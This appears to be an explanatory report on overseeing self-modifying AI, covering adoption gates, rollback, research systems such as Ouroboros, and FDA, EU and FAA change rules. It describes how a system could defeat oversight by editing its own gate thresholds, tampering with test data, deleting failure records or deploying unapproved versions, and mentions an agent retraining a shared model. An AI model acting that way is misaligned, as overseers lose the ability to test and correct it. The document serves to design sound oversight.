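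Monthly tests can leave a new component unexamined for weeks, so structural changes should trigger tests. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a general version of this for AI agents, in which an agent's permission to act depends on evidence that still applies to it. Permission granted before the agent learned something new doesn't automatically carry over. The overseer keeps a list of which evidence supports which permission and rechecks only what a change affects. The overseer can also narrow a permission without withdrawing it. After a new adapter appears, for instance, the hospital's software might keep sorting images from the old scanner but only make suggestions about images from the new one.

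The same proposal covers decisions already under way when an agent's permissions change. It gives each state of the permissions a number. If a trading agent gets approval for an order under number 41 and its permissions shrink before the order goes out, the number becomes 42 and the system rejects the order. Shajari tested the design only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. A set amount of training should also trigger tests, since weight changes can do harm even when the structure stays the same.

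A working copy lets the system train and grow without affecting the version in use. The hospital could run both versions on each day's images and act only on the old version's results. This catches faults before they reach patients, if the tests can detect them. Running both versions takes extra computing, and the hospital keeps relying on the old version in the meantime, even if it reads the new scanner's images badly.

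Rollback restores a saved version when a problem appears after adoption. It doesn't help women whose cancers the faulty version has already missed. To find them, the hospital would need to know which version analyzed each image and have radiologists reread the affected images.

### How SoftModel tests its additions

SoftModel has most of these parts. Training and growth happen in a working copy, while a separate version serves users. A gate lets the working copy replace the serving version only if it scores strictly higher on the most recent held-out examples. The gate rescores both versions each time, because an old score may no longer apply if the data has changed. If the working copy ties or does worse, the gate rejects the change and records the rejection.

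It is hard to decide when to make the comparison, because a new component needs training before it can be useful. Xie tried three approaches on two sets of data. The first was the stream of temperature records, which had no lasting change to learn. The second was artificial data in which the number of underlying patterns rose from 4 to 16, so growth should have helped. Xie counted an addition as regretted if the network ended up clearly worse than one that never grew.

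| How the gate judged an addition | Unchanging data | Increasingly varied data |
|---|---|---|
| By a short trial beforehand | All 8 additions regretted | Clearly better than the fixed network on 3 of 5 seeds |
| By a stricter trial, with a later check | Regretted additions on 2 of 5 seeds | Clearly better on 1 of 5 seeds |
| By running both versions until the grown one scored higher | Regretted addition on 1 of 5 seeds | Clearly better on 1 of 5 seeds |

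The stricter gate was slower to propose growth when errors were stable, and it compared each grown copy with an ungrown copy trained on the same examples. This comparison is needed because a trial includes extra training, which can improve a network even if the new units do nothing. If the ungrown copy improves by 0.05 and the grown one by 0.06, growth accounts for only 0.01.

After the effect of extra training was removed, growth gave almost no benefit in the short trials. The measured gain was 0.009 ± 0.017, compared with about 0.1 in the long run. (Both figures are reductions in a score that falls as a network's predicted probabilities fit the outcomes better.) Because the benefit came mostly later, a gate that required a measurable gain in a short trial would reject useful additions along with useless ones. In a separate experiment with six-step trials, the gate rejected an added layer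 that one network needed.

The stricter gate reduced regret, but it also seems to have suppressed useful growth. With only five seeds, the fall from three to one is not enough to establish this. The trial measurements make it more convincing because they explain why a cautious gate would reject additions that would have helped.

Trials can also damage the network they are meant to assess. In another setting, where networks classified sequences while new classes kept arriving, the trial examples came mostly from a single group. Training on them for 200 steps cut accuracy across all the classes from 31.4% to 16.9%. The gate then correctly rejected nearly every addition, because the copies it tested were worse. But the trial had caused the damage, so the rejections were not evidence against the additions.

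In the third approach, which avoids short trials, the old version keeps serving while the grown copy trains on the same incoming data. The copy takes over only at the first checkpoint where it scores higher. The old version then keeps running in the background for a while, in case the new one has to be withdrawn. On the unchanging data, each of the five networks kept one addition, and four avoided regret. Three of those four did better than the network that never grew, so some extra capacity helped even in this setting.

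Testing delayed each addition. SoftModel needed 30,000 to 40,000 examples to make one, and each network in the varied setting saw only 40,000 in total. A grown copy therefore had little time to be useful after it passed, which helps explain why it clearly outperformed the fixed network on only one seed. At 30,000 to 40,000 examples per addition, a screening service that reads 40,000 mammograms a year would wait nine months or more for each adapter, though the rate for real medical software could be very different.

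The experiments also exposed a fault in rollback. When a second addition was approved while the first was still on probation, the software overwrote the saved version it needed to withdraw the first. It then promoted a network whose training had gone badly wrong, with an error score of 11.38. Xie fixed this by postponing any new promotion until the probation ends, and the score on the same seed fell to 0.65. A system that frequently grows therefore needs protected backups, and staff should practise restoring them.

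### What the gate can miss

SoftModel's basic gate requires no minimum improvement, so a worthless change can pass by luck. Suppose the hospital tests each change on 200 held-out images. A worthless change alters the answers on 10 of them, and each altered answer is equally likely to become right or wrong. The chance that the new version gets more images right is about 38%. If the software tries five such changes and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 91%.

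Requiring at least six more correct answers would lower the 38% to about 5%, but it would also block small real improvements. Xie recommends such a margin and a limit on how often anyone uses the same held-out examples, but leaves the operator to set both, whereas the Two-Gate rule has a built-in margin.

A gate can also approve harmful changes if its measure doesn't detect the harm. When Xie used the side-by-side method in the sequence setting, the gate scored each version by how well its probabilities fitted the held-out examples, but the outcome that mattered was accuracy in separate exams. On three of five seeds, the networks that grew finished 3.8 to 7.7 percentage points behind those that couldn't. The check after promotion used the same measure as the gate, so it didn't detect the harm either. A later check is more useful if it measures something different. If the hospital's gate uses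 overall accuracy, for example, the later check could look for missed cancers.

Some additions become harmful only after they have passed the gate. In the sequence setting, one addition raised exam accuracy to 57%, compared with 47% for an otherwise identical network without it. After more classes arrived, the network with the addition finished at 37%, while the one without it finished at 57%. No test on the data available at the time of approval could have measured this later harm. An overseer therefore has to keep testing a component long after approving it, which is easier if a version without the component has been kept for comparison.

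The gate also depends on test data that nobody has tampered with. SoftModel's intended operator is a language model that supplies both the training examples and the held-out ones. Xie assumes that this operator may be careless but won't corrupt the tests. If someone labelled a certain kind of cancer as harmless in both sets, a version that learned to ignore it would score better at the gate. This would be harder to do if radiologists who don't train the software labelled the held-out images. Rollback needs similar protection, because SoftModel lets the operator restore any earlier version without putting it through the gate.

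Warning signals from inside the network could be used when labels are scarce, but those Xie tested often gave false alarms. Xie tracked statistics of the network's attention heads, the parts that determine which pieces of the input to combine, and raised an alarm when the statistics left their usual range. After a change in the data, the alarm came before the rise in error in 11 of 15 runs, but it also went off in 13 of 15 control runs in which the data did not change.

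An overseer learns very little from an alarm like that. If the data changes in 10% of periods and the alarm never misses a change, an alarm would raise the probability of a real change only from 10% to about 11%, because it also goes off in 87% of the other periods. A standard drift detector that monitored the network's errors did better. It found the change in all 32 runs and gave false alarms in 6 of 16, so its alarm would raise the probability to about 23%. But it reacted later and needed to know the right answers.

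Another signal was a better guide to where errors were likely. It tests whether the network's answer changes as it should when the input changes in a known way. Flipping a mammogram left to right, for example, should leave the cancer score about the same. Across three seeds, failures on this kind of test correlated with the network's errors on unfamiliar data at 0.58 to 0.68. But when Xie used a related measure of doubt to choose what to teach the network next, the teaching did harm on two of three seeds. For now, such signals are better suited to helping people decide where to look than to approving changes.

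### Why the system must not control its own gate

All of this assumes that the gate stays the same. Suppose the hospital's gate rejects any version of the software that misses more than 10% of known cancers, but the software can edit that limit. It proposes raising the limit to 100%. The gate runs the usual test, and the new version passes because it reads images the same way as before. From then on, even a version that misses every cancer can pass, although each step satisfied the rule in force at the time.

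A second gate could check changes to the first, but if the software can edit the second gate, the same problem returns. Adding more gates solves it only if at least one is beyond the system's control. That gate needn't be perfect, and people can still revise it, but the system must not have the final say over what counts as passing.

The overseer has to keep the test data, the grading model, the records and the power to deploy a version outside the system's reach, along with the gate's code. Even if a system can't edit that code, it could get the same result by changing the held-out examples, deleting failures from the record, or deploying a new version without going through the gate. It might also change the grading model by accident. In Irregular's experiment, an agent retrained a model that several services shared. If the gate had used that model to grade changes, the retraining would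 have altered the grading too.

Ordinary access controls should be enough for a system with a fixed growth rule, but an agent with access to a server is harder to contain.

### Three designs that keep approval outside

Researchers have built several systems on this principle. The three below each separate the part that proposes changes from the part that approves them, though none adds units to a neural network.

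*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that write new instructions for themselves after a failure. The agent can't edit the gate, the evaluator, the stored test cases or the record of approvals. When possible, the gate replays up to three past failures and up to two protected cases, tasks that had gone well on some measure. To pass, the new instruction must improve at least one failure by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no measure may fall by that much in any replayed case.

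Replays led to 383 rejections. In 211 of these, the instruction had fixed its target problem but made a protected case worse. A gate that tested only the target problem would have accepted all 211. The true number of harmful instructions could be higher, since the gate checked at most two protected cases each time.

When replay wasn't possible, the gate used a much weaker test. It checked whether the failure became less frequent over the next three sessions, and if there was no history to compare with, it counted the failure as having occurred in every earlier session. Under that rule, if a failure occurs in half of all sessions, an instruction that has no effect on it would still pass 87.5% of the time, because at least one of the three sessions would be free of the failure. On the one benchmark where replay was never possible, the gate rejected nothing. An overseer should therefore check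 which test a change passed as well as whether it passed.

Approved changes can also do harm in combination. In one set of runs, the agent's advantage over an unmodified agent fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active instructions rose from 13 to 70. Each instruction had passed the gate individually. A separate check of the whole set missed the decline because it flagged only drops of at least 0.05 in stored cases, and the decline was smaller and spread across many tasks. A hospital that tested each adapter alone could miss a similar gradual decline, so it should sometimes compare the current software with the version from before any growth.

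Agents with the harness scored higher than those without it in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test agents that kept every instruction they wrote, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the gate. The system cost 1.72 times as much to run and took about 1.7 to 7 times as long. The researchers also assume that the agent isn't trying to get around the system.

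*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that can rewrite its own tools, prompts and core code. A panel of language models reviews each change. The software takes a digital fingerprint of the change before and after the review, so that a different version can't be installed after approval. A separate supervising program handles the emergency stop command, and the spending limit is also outside the agent.

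The owner chooses how much the agent may edit. The most restrictive mode blocks all changes to its own code, the middle one protects the files that govern it, and the most permissive one allows changes to those files after review. The regress partly returns in the permissive mode, because reviewers can approve weaker rules for later reviewers. The stop command and the spending limit would still hold, but they can only end or limit the agent's activity, not test whether a change is safe.

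One copy of the agent ran for 161 days and made 1,085 changes to itself. Reviewers blocked 63.5% of recent attempts, and Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case of the agent resisting a shutdown. The block rate shows that the review was more than a formality, but not whether the reviewers blocked the right changes, and the researchers acknowledge that reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. The system's strong benchmark scores don't settle this either, because they come from frozen versions with self-modification turned off.

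The agent can also switch to a different underlying language model, which could change its abilities and what it refuses to do without any visible change to its code. *Ouroboros* treats such a switch as a configuration change that needs an audit. A record of structural changes should cover any outside model or service that a system starts to use.

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated robots whose skills can change through retraining, while the planner that decides which skill to use stays fixed. This gives engineers fewer places to look for the cause if a robot's behaviour changes. In the main tests, the planner simply switched between skills at set intervals, so the results don't show how well a planner that responds to events would work with changing skills.

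To test the gate, the researchers deliberately damaged 12 retrained versions. The gate compared each candidate with the current version over 30 fresh attempts each and rejected any whose average reward was more than 10% lower. It rejected all 12, which was nearly certain because the researchers had chosen damage well above that limit. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the versions they had not damaged, though some of those may have been worse anyway, since retraining can itself reduce performance.

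Losses within a 10% tolerance can add up. If the gate accepted five successive versions, each 9% worse than the last, the robot would end with 62% of its original reward. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed early version would catch this cumulative loss.

Rollback did less well than the gate. It restored the previous version when reward fell more than 15% below its recent level, and it caught 9 of the 12 damaged versions. The three it missed all came from one seed, where reward never fell that far. Rollback also didn't clearly speed up recovery, since the robots usually recovered after about one more round of training with or without it. The gate acted before a damaged skill was in use, which would matter more for a robot that could injure someone before a rollback.

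The same system had a safety filter meant to block dangerous movements. The filter prevented at least 98% of violations on five of the six tasks, but only by cancelling most of the robot's movements, and the robot completed no tasks while it was on. Without the filter, the robot had completed only one of the six tasks, in 2% of attempts, so the drop in success was small in absolute terms. But the original evaluation counted violations and not completed tasks, so a motionless robot would have received a perfect score. A gate that refused every change would look ideal by a similar measure, so an overseer also has to count the useful changes that a gate rejects.

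### Four levels of permission

An institution has to decide how much growth to allow as well as how to test it. The four main options differ in what they cost and what they protect against:

| Permission | Main cost | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid growth | The system can't add capacity when conditions change | Faults in new components | Weight changes do harm, or the system falls behind |
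| Ask first | Reviewers' time, and delay | Faults that reviewers or their tests can recognise before use | Harm appears later, or reviewers approve too readily |
| Grow within a budget and report | Automatic tests and constant monitoring | Runaway growth and unnoticed changes | A bad component does harm before anyone acts on the report |
| Grow freely | Little at first, but failures are hard to investigate | Nothing beyond the system's own safeguards | Any of the above, possibly without anyone knowing |

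Forbidding growth is the simplest rule to enforce and makes sense when conditions are stable or when engineers can install enough capacity at the start. It protects less than it appears to if the system can still retrain its weights. It can also leave people with software that no longer suits their equipment.

The time needed to approve changes in advance depends on how many systems propose them. If one hospital's software proposes four adapters a year and each review takes two days, the reviews take eight days a year. A supplier with 1,000 such hospitals would need 8,000 days a year, or about 36 full-time reviewers. With that much to review, reviewers might approve changes after a glance. The supplier could reduce the work by reviewing adapters together where the hospitals' data are similar.

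Waiting for approval can also do harm. Suppose a new scanner produces 150 images a day, and the old software makes 5 more errors per 100 of these images than a good adapter would. Waiting two weeks for approval would mean 105 extra errors. Now suppose the adapter starts work at once, and one adapter in ten is faulty and makes 20 extra errors per 100 images. If staff find and remove a faulty adapter within three days, the expected number of extra errors is at most 9. With these numbers, letting the system grow within a budget and report its changes is safer than making it ask first.

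The answer changes if radiologists read the new scanner's images without the software until someone approves the adapter. Asking first then takes up their time but exposes no patient to either version of the software. The answer also changes if faults are hard to find. A faulty adapter that went unnoticed for six months would be expected to cause about 550 extra errors, five times as many as the two-week wait. Since missed cancers can take years to be discovered, asking first is the better choice for this hospital, as long as its radiologists can read the images during the wait.

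Permission to grow can also be separate from permission to use the result. The hospital could let its software add and train adapters in a working copy, within a budget, and require approval only before an adapter affects patients. The software would still detect the need and prepare a remedy without waiting for a cue, which keeps most of the benefit of self-directed growth. Reviewers could also test a trained adapter, which is much better evidence than a proposal. This arrangement depends on the working copy having no other way to affect patients. That is easy to ensure for a fixed growth rule, but harder for an agent that can use other tools.

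Letting a system grow within a budget and report its changes is suitable when its mistakes do little harm, are quick to detect and are easy to reverse. A program that sorts a hospital's archived images for research might qualify, since staff could sort them again after an error. Even then, the program should not be able to alter the gate or the records. Free growth is hard to justify outside an isolated experiment, because reporting a change takes far less work than investigating an unexplained failure. A supplier can also choose a middle option between asking about every change and reporting it afterwards, by agreeing with a regulator in advance on which changes it may make without a new approval.

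## How much change safety regulators approve in advance

Safety regulators usually approve a product as it stands and review significant changes later. When a developer expects its software to keep changing, some regulators now also approve a plan for the changes. The developer states which changes may occur, within what limits and with what tests. A change that fits the plan can go ahead without a new application, and anything else may need a new review. The US has rules of this kind for medical devices, and the EU has them for high-risk AI. In aviation, systems that keep learning while in use are still largely a research topic.

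### Change plans for medical devices

In the US, a medical device manufacturer generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives nonbinding advice on what such a plan should contain for AI.

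FDA's August 2025 edition is now the current one, and it keeps the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also explains when a change still needs a new submission. The 2024 edition describes the parts as follows:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
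- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

The FDA recommends that a plan for future changes include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. If a new version fails its tests because of something in the plan, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

Several of FDA's recommendations address weaknesses that researchers have found in adoption gates. The manufacturer should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version, which would catch a series of small losses. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will prevent a gain in one measure from hiding an unacceptable loss in another, and how it will avoid bias if it reuses the same test data. FDA gives rollback less attention, asking only whether the manufacturer has a plan for it,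 "if applicable".

Manufacturers should state in the plan whether people or software will carry out each change. FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. Changes may also differ between hospitals if the plan describes the local conditions that justify the differences. There was little precedent for such changes when the 2024 edition came out. Healthcare Dive reported at the time that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms couldn't change over time.

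The plan may also allow retraining to change a network's architecture, such as its number of nodes or layers, but it should justify each change.

The FDA gives hypothetical examples of what a plan does and doesn't cover. In one, the plan for software that analyses skin lesions covers adding phones and tablets whose cameras meet minimum specifications. The manufacturer can add two suitable phones without a new submission, but using a heat-sensing camera would require one.

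In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient's condition is becoming unstable, and the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must make a new submission before offering this as a feature, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A new ability can therefore fall outside the plan even when the plan allowed the retraining that produced it.

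### The hospital's adapter under an FDA plan

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's mammogram software writes a plan for up to five adapters of a preset size, each for a scanner that meets stated image specifications. The software will train and test each one in a working copy before using it.

If the FDA authorises this plan and a technician announces a new scanner, the supplier can release the adapter without a new submission once the adapter passes. The same could be true if nobody announces the scanner, because nothing in the 2024 edition requires a person to give the cue. The FDA asks what triggers retraining and gives data drift as an example, so a trigger for growth would also fit the format.

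It is less clear how the supplier could justify each architectural change in advance. The supplier could explain why a new scanner might need an adapter and why the adapter has a certain size, but it couldn't describe the scanner that will trigger the third addition. The 2024 edition doesn't specify whether one explanation can cover a series of adapters. Its examples involve retraining a model or making it work with other equipment, and none describes a network that adds components while in use.

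Testing would be a bigger obstacle. FDA says that test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. If only one hospital has the new scanner, that hospital can't meet the standard alone.

Cancers are also rare. At the rate in the London trial, a hospital would need to screen about 25,000 women to collect 200 cases, which would take seven or eight months at a service that does 40,000 mammograms a year. Even then, if the software found 85% of them, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. Collecting enough evidence on an adapter that appeared overnight could therefore take most of a year. Pooling images from several hospitals with the same scanner would shorten the wait.

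A sixth adapter would be outside the plan and would probably need a new submission. FDA expects that most changes to the plan itself would also need one, so the software couldn't relax an authorised limit or test on its own. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the agency can seek remedies including seizure of the device.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements, before it goes on the market. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and included them in the technical documentation.

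Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists this term among those that the Act either doesn't define or defines in a way that leaves many questions open.

It is unclear whether adding an adapter would require a new assessment under the Act. The European Commission's text of *Recital 128*, a passage that helps readers interpret the Act, gives a change of "software architecture" as an example of a change that may require one. It exempts changes to "the algorithm and the performance" of systems that continue to learn, provided that the provider determined those changes in advance and the assessment covered them. A new adapter could fit either description, because it changes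 the network's architecture but is also a way for the system to learn.

The exemption can probably cover an adapter, because lawmakers wrote it specifically for systems that keep learning. The supplier would have to document the type of adapter, its limits and its tests at the initial assessment. It would then not matter whether the software later waited for a cue. But the supplier could promise only a minimum level of performance, since it couldn't know exactly how well a future adapter would work. It is unclear from the text whether a minimum is enough.

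If the supplier hadn't planned for adapters, adding one would require a new assessment only if it affected compliance or changed what the software was for. An adapter that changed how many cancers the software found could easily affect compliance, since accuracy is one of the Act's requirements.

For systems that continue to learn, Article 15(4) of the Act also requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose 100 women have a faint kind of cancer and the software flags 60 of them. Doctors confirm those cancers, but the hospital's records list the other 40 women as healthy. An adapter trained on these records will learn to treat many faint cancers as harmless. If the held-out labels come from the same records, an adapter that repeats the old mistakes may even do better at the adoption gate. Asking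 radiologists to reread a sample of the images the software cleared would help break the loop. The same problem arises if the software retrains its existing weights, so the requirement applies whether or not the system grows.

These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set them to start on August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone them to August 2, 2028 at the latest. Until these duties begin, the hospital's supplier still has to follow the EU's existing law on medical devices.

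### Aircraft that learn in service

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates AI systems that are fixed in service ("learned AI") from those that keep learning ("learning AI") in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024. The developer of a learned system can train a new version on data collected from flights, but each version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of a learning system, so "the safety assurance strategy will need to address the learning itself".

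The roadmap doesn't say how to do that. It suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification, in which a regulator would recertify the system at intervals. The FAA gave this work a lower priority and expected it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years, while it thought regulators might agree on methods for safety-critical learned systems in three to five years.

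Suppose an aircraft has a camera system that helps pilots identify runways. An airport installs a new kind of lighting, and the system responds by adding a module. If it uses the module at the next landing, it counts as learning AI, for which the roadmap offers no established route to approval. This isn't a formal ban, but it would in effect rule out the module on a passenger aircraft for now. The FAA encourages companies to gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft and small drones first.

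The result changes if the system trains the module in a separate copy and the manufacturer tests the module before installing it. The aircraft then carries a learned system with frequent updates, which the existing approach can accommodate, even though the growth rule could be the same in both cases. The result depends on whether the new component can affect a flight before someone has checked it. The roadmap does not distinguish between adding components and changing weights.

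The FAA also plans research on runtime assurance for learned systems, in which a monitor checks a system's outputs against a preset limit and a backup can take over if necessary. This might suit a growing system because the limit doesn't depend on the network's structure. But it works only if the monitor can recognise a dangerous output. A monitor can detect that an aircraft is descending too fast, but it can't determine from a mammogram score of 0.2 whether the software has missed a cancer.

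In Europe, most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aviation. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the amendments as of July 30, 2026, lists only a few articles that apply to the product group that includes civil aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing separate rules in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

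Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency's first proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It applies to systems that use supervised learning, which relies on labelled examples, or unsupervised learning, which doesn't. The agency plans to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later. These categories don't specify when a system learns. The runway system could learn from labelled examples in a laboratory or in service, so its learning method alone doesn't determine whether it could keep growing after approval.

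### One component under four sets of rules

| Rules | New component that people plan and test before use | Component that the system adds without a cue | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Allowed if it follows an authorised plan | Possible if the plan covers automatic changes and the component passes its tests | Whether one justification can cover a series of components |
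| EU AI Act | No new assessment if the original one covered it | Probably the same | Whether a new component counts as continued learning or a change of software architecture |
| FAA roadmap | Possible after safety assurance of the new version | No established route if it enters use before safety assurance | How to assure the learning itself |
| EASA's first proposal | Could be within scope if it assists people and uses a covered learning method | Not settled by the categories | Whether learning may continue in service |

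The lack of a cue is not decisive under any of these regimes, which depend more on whether the developer planned the change and whether anyone tested the result before use. An overseer who wants to know when a system starts to grow would need the plan to require notification.

### Approving limits when the change is unknown

Advance approval is easiest when the developer can describe the change, but self-directed growth is useful partly because it can meet needs nobody foresaw. A list of specific pre-approved changes could therefore exclude the cases in which growth would help most.

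A supplier could reply that it can set the limits and the tests in advance even if it can't describe the change. The plan in the skin-lesion example already does this by specifying a minimum standard for cameras without naming every phone. A plan for the hospital could similarly specify the size and number of adapters, the images they may handle and the results they must achieve.

How well a plan approved in advance works depends on which details of the change were unforeseen. If the hospital knows that it will replace a scanner but not when, the plan can cover the change fully. If the replacement is a model that doesn't exist yet, the plan can still work as long as the new scanner's images meet the plan's specifications. But if the new scanner produces three-dimensional images and the plan covers only flat ones, the planned tests may not be suitable and the labelled images may not exist.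 The growth trigger would probably fire in all three cases, but the plan provides adequate tests only in the first two.

One solution is to give the trigger an upper limit as well as a lower one. The software might add an adapter when the novelty score is between 1 and 4, but send the images to radiologists and notify the supplier when the score is higher. This wouldn't be completely reliable, because a novelty score measures how unfamiliar an image is, not whether the tests are suitable. So the plan should also list the types of image it covers, and the software should check for them directly.

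A plan that covers more changes needs more evidence. The FDA says more comprehensive testing can potentially support a wider set of changes, and it asks manufacturers to assess the combined effect of all the planned changes. This work grows quickly with the number of possible components. If the software could include or omit each of five planned adapters, there would be 32 possible combinations. With 20 adapters, there would be more than a million. Each combination could also have many different weights, depending on the data. A plan is therefore easier to assess if it allows the system to add only a few components.

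Even a careful plan can become outdated, because a component can pass its tests and later become harmful, as one of Xie's did. Recurrent certification could address this. For example, a regulator might authorise five adapters for two years, then require new results from the supplier before the software could add more. This would lose some of the convenience of advance approval, but it would prevent a single decision from covering changes indefinitely.

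The rules for medical devices are still developing. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that an international forum of medical-device regulators has issued guidance meant to align countries' rules on these plans. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI and monitor them after release. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

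### Where to draw the line for self-improving AI

Advance approval is harder for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, because an agent may be able to change itself in many ways. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks which configurations need stronger safeguards and how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps produce better AI that can then make further improvements.

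Structural growth would be a poor test because it would include a small adapter for a new scanner but exclude the retraining in Irregular's experiment. Testing for any use of AI in development would be too broad, since even asking a model to correct a few lines of code would count.

A more useful criterion is which parts of the improvement process the system controls. The case for stronger safeguards would be much greater if an agent like Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents could also retrain its underlying model, alter the tests or release a new version without approval. A developer can check these permissions before starting the system, but can't reliably predict everything the system might learn. The check has to cover everything the agent can actually access, including anything it can reach by accident.

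A system may also change faster than evaluators can test it. Suppose evaluators need ten days to test each version and the system produces one version a day. After 30 days, they will have tested three versions and 27 will be waiting. If each new version helps to build the next, the one in use could result from many changes that nobody has examined. A developer could prevent this by allowing only approved versions to work on their successors. The system would then improve no faster than the evaluators could test it, which would be a disadvantage for a developer racing competitors.
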